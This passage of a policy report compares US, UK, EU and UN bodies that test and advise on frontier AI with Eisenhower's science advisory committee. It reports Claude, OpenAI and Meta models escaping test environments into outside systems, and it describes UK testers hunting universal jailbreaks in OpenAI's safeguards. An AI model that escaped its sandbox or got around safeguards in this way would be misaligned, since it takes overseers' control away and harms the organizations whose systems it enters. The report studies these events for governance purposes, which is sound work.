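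The halt was not complete. In July the center and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a new Chinese open-weight model. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks.

In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with the center. Its 600 questions concern procedures with both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 models on it. They got roughly half the questions right on average, and the best got about two-thirds. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible dangerous use.

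Like PSAC's panels, this partnership lets a small office use outside specialists. Scale also sells testing services to governments and companies, so it benefits when a test shows that more testing is needed. The public therefore heard about this work from a company with a financial interest in it, while the center's own reports on American models stayed inside the government.

### A summer on the sidelines

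In early summer the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Mythos and another model, Fable. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer attributes it to a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. The center seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Officials reportedly briefed Fall on the model's technical capabilities, but the center's evaluations appear to have had little effect on the decision.

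This account relies on unnamed sources, and the center's results could have influenced officials without anyone mentioning it to a reporter. But other reports describe technical staff as marginal in these discussions. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Cairncross and Bessent were fighting over the response to AI, and that each side thought the other had handled it badly. Several of the White House's technical advisers were leaving at the same time.

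Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Khanna's letter said the White House had pushed him out. His departure is consistent with either account. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the center's acting director. The Commerce Department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still didn't have one in early November.

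### A framework that only some companies have seen

The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August and presented it at the White House on August 4 to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which agreed to it. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News (2026).

Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people familiar with the meeting. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, if they are "state-of-the-art" and present a national security risk. A source said that the framework did not clearly define either condition. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready for release, and officials from several agencies will review it. During the review, the model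 stays in a secure environment that records who uses it, and even the developer's employees may have limited access.

Open-weight models seem to be outside the framework. Excluding them makes some practical sense, because American officials can't ask a Chinese developer to wait 30 days, and they can test an open-weight model as soon as it comes out. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so testing it before release would be especially useful. Smaller American developers of open-weight models also worry that customers will prefer products the government has reviewed.

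The secrecy drew criticism from groups that usually disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, argued that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only the companies know its contents. The Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, warned that hidden rules encourage abuse and cronyism. The strongest defense of secrecy is that a developer who knew the hacking test could train a model to fail it. That justifies hiding the test, but not the definition of which models are covered, how long a review takes or how a developer can object to the result. The large companies already know most of this, so the secrecy mainly affects their smaller competitors and the public.

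### Moving the testers closer to the president

In October the administration planned to have three senior officials from the center report to Kratsios and Cairncross at the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributed this to the news site The Information, which had heard it from a White House official. The official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders should be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. In November the Associated Press cited two former government officials who said that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two remained anonymous to protect current staff from retaliation.

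Critics fear that political appointees could now alter or suppress findings that embarrass the administration or a friendly company. Neither report gives an example of an altered finding. But the center's public reports had already stopped before the move, while it was still fully under the Commerce Department, and Cairncross had helped give the order to stop them. The move therefore gives more authority to an official who has already limited what the center can publish.

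PSAC's history suggests that officials are more likely to suppress expert findings than to alter them. Nobody in Nixon's White House is known to have rewritten Garwin's report on the supersonic transport, but officials kept it secret for more than two years. Similarly, the center might find that a model is dangerous, and officials might announce only that the government had reviewed the model.

Supporters of the move think the center could gain standing, and perhaps money, from being closer to Trump. PSAC's early years partly support this view. The committee's predecessor achieved little from inside another agency, whereas Killian could take a panel's findings to Eisenhower within days. The center's problems in the summer of 2026 also show that being in the Commerce Department gave it little influence.

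However, Eisenhower had been asking these scientists for advice before he moved them into the White House. Trump has not shown a similar interest in the center's work, and its staff would report to two of his aides. According to The Information, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier. If so, they already had a role in running it during the months when it had little influence. Working for Cairncross may also make it harder for the center to persuade Bessent, his rival. The White House can request more money for the center, but Congress decides whether to provide it.

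Secrecy by itself is a weak objection to the new arrangement, since most of PSAC's advice was confidential too. Eisenhower often benefited from confidential advice because he read it and opponents such as Teller had the clearances to challenge it. The NSA and the British institute could challenge some of the center's findings in the same way. The arrangement would be much worse if only officials who already favored a decision saw the test results.

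### Who can afford to disagree

PSAC's members earned their living outside the government. A member who quit in protest still had a laboratory or a university chair. Garwin could testify against the supersonic transport because IBM paid his salary. The president knew that members had this freedom, although most never used it.

The center's employees work for the government full time and need their superiors' permission to publish. They can resign too, and people with their skills should have little trouble finding another job. But many of the best-paid jobs are at the developers whose models they test, which gives an ambitious employee a reason to avoid quarrels with those companies as well as with the government.

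Testers who resigned would also lose access to the evidence. Garwin could explain in public why a heavier aircraft makes a louder boom, using physics that anyone could check. A tester who left the center could experiment on released models, but could not lawfully disclose what an unreleased model had done if a confidentiality agreement covered that information.

The center's dependence on developers has no real equivalent in PSAC's history. A developer that dislikes the center's report on one model can withhold the next, whereas the Air Force could not withhold an aircraft design because it disliked a panel's report on the last one. Developers may have more reason to withhold models since the summer, because the department that houses the center also blocked Mythos and Fable. A developer that gives the center early access to a model now has to consider whether the results will help someone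 in the government stop its release.

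## Presidential advice on AI in the United States, 2025 and 2026

Michael Kratsios, one of the two White House officials who were to oversee the testing center's leaders, also co-chairs PCAST, the present-day council that most resembles PSAC. Trump re-established PCAST on January 23, 2025, three days after he returned to office, but named no members for 14 months.

According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), Trump's executive order allowed the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) up to 24 members from outside the federal government and set it to expire after two years. He extended it in September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Members receive travel expenses but no salary. The order lets the co-chairs request security clearances for members and for people in temporary groups (White House, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*). PCAST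 could therefore bring in a specialist for one question and show that person secret information, much as PSAC's panels did.

In its first year the council did very little in public. Its executive director, the roboticist Lynne Parker, left in August 2025, according to *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST*, an article by FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies. In February 2026 members of Congress complained in a letter (Office of Representative Foushee, 2026) that there was no recent public record of PCAST's members or activities. They also pointed out that the administration's review of its scientific achievements in 2025 did not mention the council.

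During this time, David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised Trump on AI as the White House "AI and crypto czar." He worked on Trump's AI Action Plan and on orders that reduced regulation of the industry. Sacks had also raised $12 million for Trump's 2024 campaign at a fundraiser in his home, according to *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026), a critical account by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group. Trump already had an AI policy when he filled PCAST, and he made Sacks, who had helped shape that policy, the council's other co-chair.

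### The first 13 members

On March 25, 2026, the White House named 13 members of the council and said that more would follow. The council would focus mainly on the opportunities and challenges that new technologies bring to American workers, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) lists the members' positions, and the Revolving Door Project describes most of the interests shown here.

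| Member | Company or institution | Interest in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | At least 125 AI investments, including OpenAI |
| Sergey Brin | Google, co-founder | Develops frontier AI |
| Safra Catz | Oracle, vice chair | Builds data centers for OpenAI |
| Michael Dell | Dell Technologies, chief executive | Sells servers for AI |
| Jacob DeWitte | Oklo, chief executive | Develops nuclear reactors and expects demand from AI |
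| Fred Ehrsam | Coinbase, co-founder | Co-founded a firm that invests in AI |
| Larry Ellison | Oracle, executive chairman | Builds data centers for OpenAI |
| David Friedberg | Investor and head of a crop technology company | Invests in companies that use AI |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia, chief executive | Sells AI chips and needs export licenses |
| John Martinis | University of California, Santa Barbara | Not on the Revolving Door Project's list |
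| Bob Mumgaard | Commonwealth Fusion Systems, chief executive | Has agreed to sell power to Google's parent company |
| Lisa Su | AMD, chief executive | Sells AI chips and needs export licenses |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta, chief executive | Develops AI models and is building data centers |

R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* counts every member, including Martinis, as having a financial interest in the growth of AI, but these interests are very different. DeWitte's company would benefit if data centers needed more electricity, but so would many other power companies. Huang and Su need the government's permission to sell advanced chips in China. In return for export licenses, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 25 percent of their revenue from these sales, so the government also has a financial interest in them.

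Earlier councils had many more academics. Taylor reports that of the 15 people who served on PCAST in Trump's first term, eight were university scientists and only two were chief executives. The other five ran research or technology at their companies. Biden's council included 20 members of the National Academies, which elect leading scientists, engineers and doctors.

PSAC's membership in 1958 resembled today's council even less. Four of its 18 members worked for companies: James Fisk and William Baker of Bell Telephone Laboratories, Edwin Land of Polaroid, and James Doolittle of Shell Oil. Most of the others worked at universities or research institutes. Bell's work on missile defense gave Fisk and Baker a stake in a subject PSAC advised on, but the professors far outnumbered them. Land ran his own company, as Huang does, but Polaroid's camera sales did not depend on Eisenhower's missile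 decisions.

The council has technical knowledge despite having few professors. Four of its members hold doctorates, and Brin, Huang and Su belong to the National Academy of Engineering, according to the National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). Martinis has a Nobel Prize. The critics also have interests of their own. FABBS represents fields that Biden's council had promoted and the new one seems likely to ignore.

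A more specific worry is that the members' knowledge covers only some of the council's work. None of the 13 is known mainly for work on infectious disease or biological weapons, although the administration has since asked the council to study biosecurity. Friedberg, whose company modifies crops, probably comes closest. Bethe's 1958 panel had the same weakness because it included no seismologist. PSAC corrected this by appointing a second panel, and PCAST could fill its own gap by adding biologists to a temporary group.

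### Conflict-of-interest rules for the council

Under the 1962 conflict-of-interest law, part-time advisers need a waiver to take part in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances. Members of earlier PCASTs received waivers. When the White House announced the new members, it did not say whether they had waivers or whether the public would see their financial disclosures.

The law would probably keep Huang out of a discussion about whether Nvidia should get a specific export license. It is less clear whether it applies to a general assessment of AI's risks. Broad advice on a technology used across the whole economy is usually not a "particular matter," but the government also applies the term to decisions focused on a small, identifiable group of companies. Advice on how to control frontier models might qualify, because so few companies build them.

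Sacks's case shows how little the public can check. The Revolving Door Project cites a New York Times analysis that found 708 technology investments in his financial disclosure, 449 of them in AI. He and his firm had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency-related investments when he joined the government. As a special government employee, he could work no more than 130 days a year for the government.

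The Office of Senator Warren (2025) calculated in a September letter that Sacks would have reached the limit on his working days by July 25 if he had worked every business day. His firm said he divided his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The White House counted only the days he worked as AI czar and had not made the total public.

The day after the White House announced the PCAST members, Sacks said his time as a special government employee had ended and he was leaving the czar's job. According to Reuters, he expected to make recommendations on a wider range of technologies as co-chair. The 130-day limit on special government employees suits a council member much better than a White House official. But his move to PCAST does not remove the conflict between his investments and his advice.

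### A safety accord signed by the companies

By the fall of 2026 the administration was under pressure to respond to several incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments and into other organizations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term Trump prefers for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta and Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the accord says each company should have:

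1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. The risks they cover include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure that problems get fixed.

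The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord leaves open the possibility of making these measures law, but for now it has no penalties or deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding." Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

By requiring outside auditors, the accord goes further than relying on the developers' word. But the auditors report to the company's board, so a government official may never learn what they found. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the accord only "a start" and Sacks praising the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks thus publicly endorsed the arrangement about two weeks before his council was asked to help assess how well companies control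 their models.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump named four officials to lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force ("the Force"). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The others are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

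The Force coordinates the government's work on AI and is supposed to consult companies, public interest groups, religious organizations and others. It has no budget or legal powers of its own, but its leaders have considerable powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission, for example, was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped their test environments. These powers give companies a reason to take the Force seriously, though they may also make companies more careful about what they tell it.

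The Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Michael is to set up a system for developers to warn the government early about break-ins and "jailbreaks," tricks that get around a model's safeguards. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, are to lead a working group on the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the four leaders warned companies that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated." But the White House said no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

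At the same meeting, the Force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from PCAST. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists its three subjects:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other uses of AI that can be either helpful or harmful
- control of models and accountability for what they do

This is closer to how PSAC worked than anything NAIAC was asked to do. Senior officials with access to the president wanted advice on a defined set of questions, and they had a deadline. The National Security Council had used PSAC in a similar way on nuclear testing. But the deadline is tight if the Force wants to use PCAST's findings in its own recommendations. PCAST would have less than four months to study three subjects, while PSAC's pesticides panel took eight months to study one.

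PCAST does not appear to have published a report on any of these subjects by early December. The Force had also not yet made its recommendations on December 3, when *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) offered it advice on what to propose.

### What executives can tell a president

Supporters of a council of executives can point out that its members know things the president cannot learn elsewhere. Huang and Su know what the next AI chips will do and how many their companies can sell. Brin returned to Google in 2023 and has pushed its work on AI products. Zuckerberg can also decide what Meta tells the president far more freely than the AI developers' employees on NAIAC could speak for their companies.

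Some of the executives can also reach the president quickly, as PSAC's chairmen could. Huang said on a podcast that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited him to call whenever he needed access to Trump or the administration, and that officials had always been available when he called. But Huang got this access as the head of Nvidia, before he joined PCAST, so the council adds little to his influence. Its report would be useful mainly if it gave Trump something he could not get by talking to Huang.

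The council's knowledge of frontier AI also has gaps. Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, noted that the council did not include Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman or anyone from Microsoft. Nobody from Anthropic is on it either. OpenAI is indirectly connected to the council through Andreessen's investment in it and its data center deals with Oracle. But two of the three developers whose models had escaped from test environments had no executive on the council, which was to study how to control models.

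Adding executives from OpenAI and Anthropic would fill this gap but increase the number of members with a stake in the result. The Revolving Door Project argues that the council lets its members lobby the president directly, but this was a prediction made six weeks after the appointments, before the council had produced any work. The accord is more concrete evidence of a conflict of interest, because Zuckerberg and Huang signed it and now belong to a council that is supposed to assess whether companies like theirs keep their models under control.

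The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* makes a similar criticism of the accord. In it, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, argues that self-regulation can work, but that nobody will trust the six companies if they decide what safety means and who checks it. He wants a national laboratory or a similar research center to help choose what to measure.

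Competition between the members might provide some protection, since Google and Meta have good reasons to point out each other's mistakes, as Bethe and Teller did. But Bethe and Teller disagreed on the main question, whether the country should stop nuclear testing. Google and Meta compete for customers and engineers, but both would benefit from light regulation. Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, is not on the council.

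Competition also makes it harder to give the council good evidence. Kratsios could ask the testing center for its results on unreleased models, which would be more useful than the members' opinions. But developers gave the center access to these models in confidence, and OpenAI would not want Zuckerberg or Brin to see in detail what its next model can do. A security clearance would not solve this, because the developers are protecting the information from competitors as well as foreign spies. PCAST could let a temporary group of outside scientists examine the results and give the executives only a summary, but then the executives would have to rely on the scientists' judgment.

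### Trust through political and commercial alliance

Trump seems to trust several of these advisers, and many of them have supported him politically or financially. Andreessen gave $2.5 million to a group supporting his 2024 campaign, and Catz gave $1 million to another. Meta and Nvidia each contributed $1 million to his inauguration. Michael Dell and his wife pledged $6.25 billion to children's savings accounts named after Trump, although most of the benefit goes to the children.

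An adviser can share a president's politics and still give good advice. Eisenhower also chose scientists who shared his general outlook, and a president is unlikely to listen to people he regards as opponents. However, Eisenhower wanted PSAC mainly to check the claims of people asking him for money or permission, such as Air Force generals. Many of Trump's advisers are in the generals' position, since they run the companies whose claims a president would want checked.

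Most of PCAST's members share a stake in AI policy, the council's most important subject, much as PSAC's members shared a stake in research funding when they advised on it.

There is some evidence that the companies' leaders can influence Trump. In September he suggested that he would restrain the AI industry, saying the Justice Department would watch it closely. About a week later, the accord encouraged the companies to set their own safety standards, which Nguyen sees as a concession by Trump. But this is weak evidence that the executives changed his mind, because he had long resisted new AI rules and the September remark may have been the exception. He also moved toward what the companies wanted, so the episode is little evidence of whether the executives would tell him something that hurt their business.

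PSAC's members persuaded Eisenhower to put the space program under civilian control, and most had no company that would profit from the change. The present council is not known to have done anything comparable. This may be partly because private advice takes a long time to become public. Historians learned much of what PSAC told Eisenhower only after the government opened its files.

Members of the present council also have more to lose by disagreeing with the president than Garwin had, because IBM's business did not depend on the supersonic transport. If Huang angered Trump, Nvidia could lose an export license worth far more than his place on PCAST. Zuckerberg also has a reason to avoid conclusions that would embarrass Meta or the administration. As of May 2026, the FTC was appealing its loss in an antitrust case against Meta, and Ferguson, who now helps lead the Force that asked for the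 council's report, had said he might drop the case if Trump told him to.

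## Advisory and testing bodies in Britain, the EU and the UN

Four bodies outside the United States also give governments expert advice on frontier AI, and no American president can close them. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models, much as the US testing center does. The International AI Safety Report summarizes research for about 30 governments. A European Union (EU) scientific panel can warn regulators about a particular model, and a United Nations (UN) scientific panel reports to all member states.

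### Britain's AI Security Institute

The institute began as a task force under Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister. In June 2023 Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to run it with £100 million in initial funding. Hogarth reported directly to Sunak and the technology secretary, and the government said he would sell his personal stakes in companies that build large AI models. The task force became the AI Safety Institute in November, at a summit Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park. As with PSAC, the leader who created the body already wanted its advice.

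The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million a year, while the US center's regular budget is $10 million. The institute also has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. HM Treasury promised it another £120 million in October, according to *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Testers need this money because a model that fails a hacking task on a small computing budget may succeed on a larger one. In July the institute warned that low-budget tests can lead officials to underestimate a model, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

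Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, many of them from developers and universities. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, once led OpenAI's governance team and by mid-2026 was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Killian had a similar double role as PSAC's chairman and Eisenhower's aide. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has attracted these people despite paying less than private companies. But the companies can hire them back, so its testers face the same temptation as the Americans to stay on good terms with developers.

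In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change was smaller than this suggests, since the institute still studies whether models behave as intended, how they influence people's views and whether they could evade human control.

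No statute protects the institute, and it is no longer clear which ministry it belongs to. At the end of November 2026 its website still named the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had given a speech in October for a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The institute has nevertheless outlasted the government that created it. The current prime minister, Labour's Andy Burnham, gave Sunak credit for founding it when he appeared before a committee of MPs in November, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

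### A test of OpenAI's safeguards

In 2025 the institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using two OpenAI products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, to develop biological weapons. OpenAI described the work in a September 2025 post about its cooperation with British and American testers. The company gave the institute early versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and its internal rules on what to block. The testers could also read the reasoning of the automated monitor that checked conversations, which helped them work out why attacks succeeded or failed.

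The institute's testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. When they found a weakness, they reported it, OpenAI tried to fix it, and they attacked again. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, which OpenAI said it used to strengthen its safeguards. This is better evidence of influence than exists for most of NAIAC's recommendations, because it comes from the company that made the changes. But OpenAI had a reason to describe its cooperation with government testers favorably.

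The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, gives a rough measure of how much safeguards can improve. The testers needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, in another released six months later. But the comparison covers only two models, and seven hours is not long for someone trying to build a weapon. The testers also eventually found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined.

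The *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models but presents the results in aggregate, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). A reader can see that safeguards have improved, but not which company has the weakest ones. Developers are probably more willing to share unreleased models with testers who do not embarrass them, so the institute may have to be discreet to keep its access. Narayan was similarly general in a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, saying that the institute had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities in models.

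### Seventeen days without new American models

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Sean Cairncross, who heads that office, had also been among those who told the US testing center to stop publishing. A senior official said the request applied to OpenAI and Anthropic "because they're American companies."

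Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and offered it only to American organizations. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model for British testing.

The White House said it wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models (Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026)). This concern is reasonable for a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software, because each new recipient adds some risk of a leak. But British testers might find dangers that the Americans miss, and any delay leaves less time to fix them before release.

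The White House soon reversed itself. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models after work with developers and the US government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access.

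The British government could only negotiate, because the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In November 2024 Kyle said the government would make the developers' voluntary agreements binding, but two years later Parliament had not passed such a law. Even a British law might not have helped much in September, since Anthropic would have had to choose between a British order and a White House request.

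Britain depends on the same companies in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic are due to give a new government biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in free use of their models. The laboratory is separate from the institute, and nothing suggests that the gift has affected any test. But the gift gives ministers another reason to avoid a quarrel with two companies whose models the institute examines.

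### A letter to the prime minister

The clearest sign of the institute's standing is a letter its directors sent to the Prime Minister, dated November 29. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) briefed him on companies that use AI to build their next models. The directors wrote that AI systems might advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them," but they were highly uncertain about this and equally unsure whether AI could ever build better AI with no human involvement.

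The next day Burnham read the MPs two passages of the letter, and he had it published that afternoon. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next meeting of the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027. PSAC's members could seldom expect their advice to get this kind of publicity.

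It is less clear whether the letter changed Burnham's mind. He had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda. He spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday, November 28, the day before the date on the letter. He told the MPs that he had taken considerable advice before the hearing, and that his announcement came from conversations with the companies, the institute and other leaders. The letter probably came too late to shape the policy and instead gave it public scientific support. But the institute had also been talking to Burnham in the preceding days, so it may have influenced him before it put its advice in writing.

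Burnham can draw attention to the institute's work, but he still has to ask developers to cooperate. At the hearing Liam Byrne, a Labour MP whose committee had just published a report on AI safety, said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about its use of AI for safety work. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept Burnham's principles, which include openness about risks and checks by independent experts. Burnham answered that some people in the companies had become worried and wanted governments to intervene. Their concern is encouraging, but it does not oblige the companies to give the institute access to their models.

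### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit also commissioned a review of what scientists know about the most capable AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind today's models, leads the review, and the British institute provides the secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. Because the subject changes quickly, Bengio's team published two shorter updates in autumn 2025, before the latest edition in February 2026.

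About 100 experts contribute to each full edition. Writers draft the chapters from existing research, and senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel comment on the drafts. The panel's experts are nominated by some 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies. Governments can have their nominees object to a passage, but Bengio and the writers have the final say. Governments have more power over the UN's climate panel, because they approve its summaries for policymakers line by line.

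The *International AI Safety Report* describes what AI can do, what risks it creates and how well the available safeguards work, but it does not recommend policies. PSAC would have been much less useful to Eisenhower under such a rule. Its missile panel told him which missile program to cancel, while a review of the evidence would have left him to work out the budget implications himself.

The main argument for the rule is that governments with very different policies can accept the same description of the evidence. A minister who opposes regulation cannot dismiss the report as an argument for it. But leaving out recommendations does not remove all political judgment from the text. Although the scientists at Geneva in 1958 also had a purely technical assignment, many people read their conclusions as support for a test ban. Giving one danger a chapter and another a paragraph also affects what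 ministers worry about.

The rule also did not keep every government's support. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the new edition after backing the previous one. The report was published anyway, because publication did not require American approval.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's panel has the closest connection to legal power. The AI Act of 2024 set it up to help enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, chooses up to 60 members for renewable two-year terms. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

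The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a particular model. The Act lays out what may follow:

1. The panel explains in writing why it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level," or that it is capable enough to fall under the Act's strictest rules. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.
2. The AI Office may demand information from the developer or evaluate the model, and it can appoint members of the panel to help. The Commission can require access to the model, including its source code.
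3. The Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin to impose these fines in August 2026. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer if the panel needs it for its work. Neither PSAC nor the British institute had any such power over a private company.

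However, the Commission can decide not to act on an alert, and the Act does not require it to publish the alert or explain its decision to the public. The commissioners also have to consider Europe's trade relations with Washington and its wish for more AI investment, neither of which is the panel's concern. An alert is likely to be most useful when the AI Office already wants to investigate and needs scientific support.

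The Act requires panel members to be independent of any company that provides AI systems or models, to take instructions from no one, and to publicly declare their interests. These rules are much stricter than FACA's requirement of balanced membership. They would exclude most of Trump's present council and the developers' employees who served on NAIAC.

It also excludes the people who know most about unreleased models. PSAC's pesticides panel managed without company scientists as members, but much of its evidence was public. The EU's panel can partly fill this gap if the Commission is willing to demand developers' private evidence. Public declarations can reveal a professor's research funding from a developer, but they are less likely to reveal a more general interest, such as a specialist's wish for governments to take their field seriously.

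### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

The panel's members serve for three years in their personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may have the same nationality or employer. This prevents any one country or company from dominating the panel, but it also limits how many members can come from the few countries and companies that build frontier models. The panel deals only with civilian uses of AI, whereas PSAC also advised on military matters.

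The panel first met on March 3, 2026. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. On July 1 it published a preliminary report on seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on jobs, security, human rights and culture (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). The panel had four months to prepare the report for a UN meeting in Geneva in July, and the report covered more subjects than NAIAC had been asked to cover in its early papers on frontier risks.

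The UN panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). By November, METR, an American research group that measures AI abilities, estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months on its own tasks, which mostly involve software. The two measures may differ, but an annual report on AI can be out of date before most governments have acted on it.

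The need for agreement also creates a different problem. A text that 40 people from different countries can all accept will tend to avoid naming who is at fault, a weakness the National Academy's pesticide committees shared. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the UN panel's definition of AI barely mentions the people who design and train the systems. He thinks the panel was trying to be neutral and ended up hiding the companies' responsibility. One definition is weak evidence for this, especially since he also quotes a sentence in the report that attributes most harm to design and deployment decisions.

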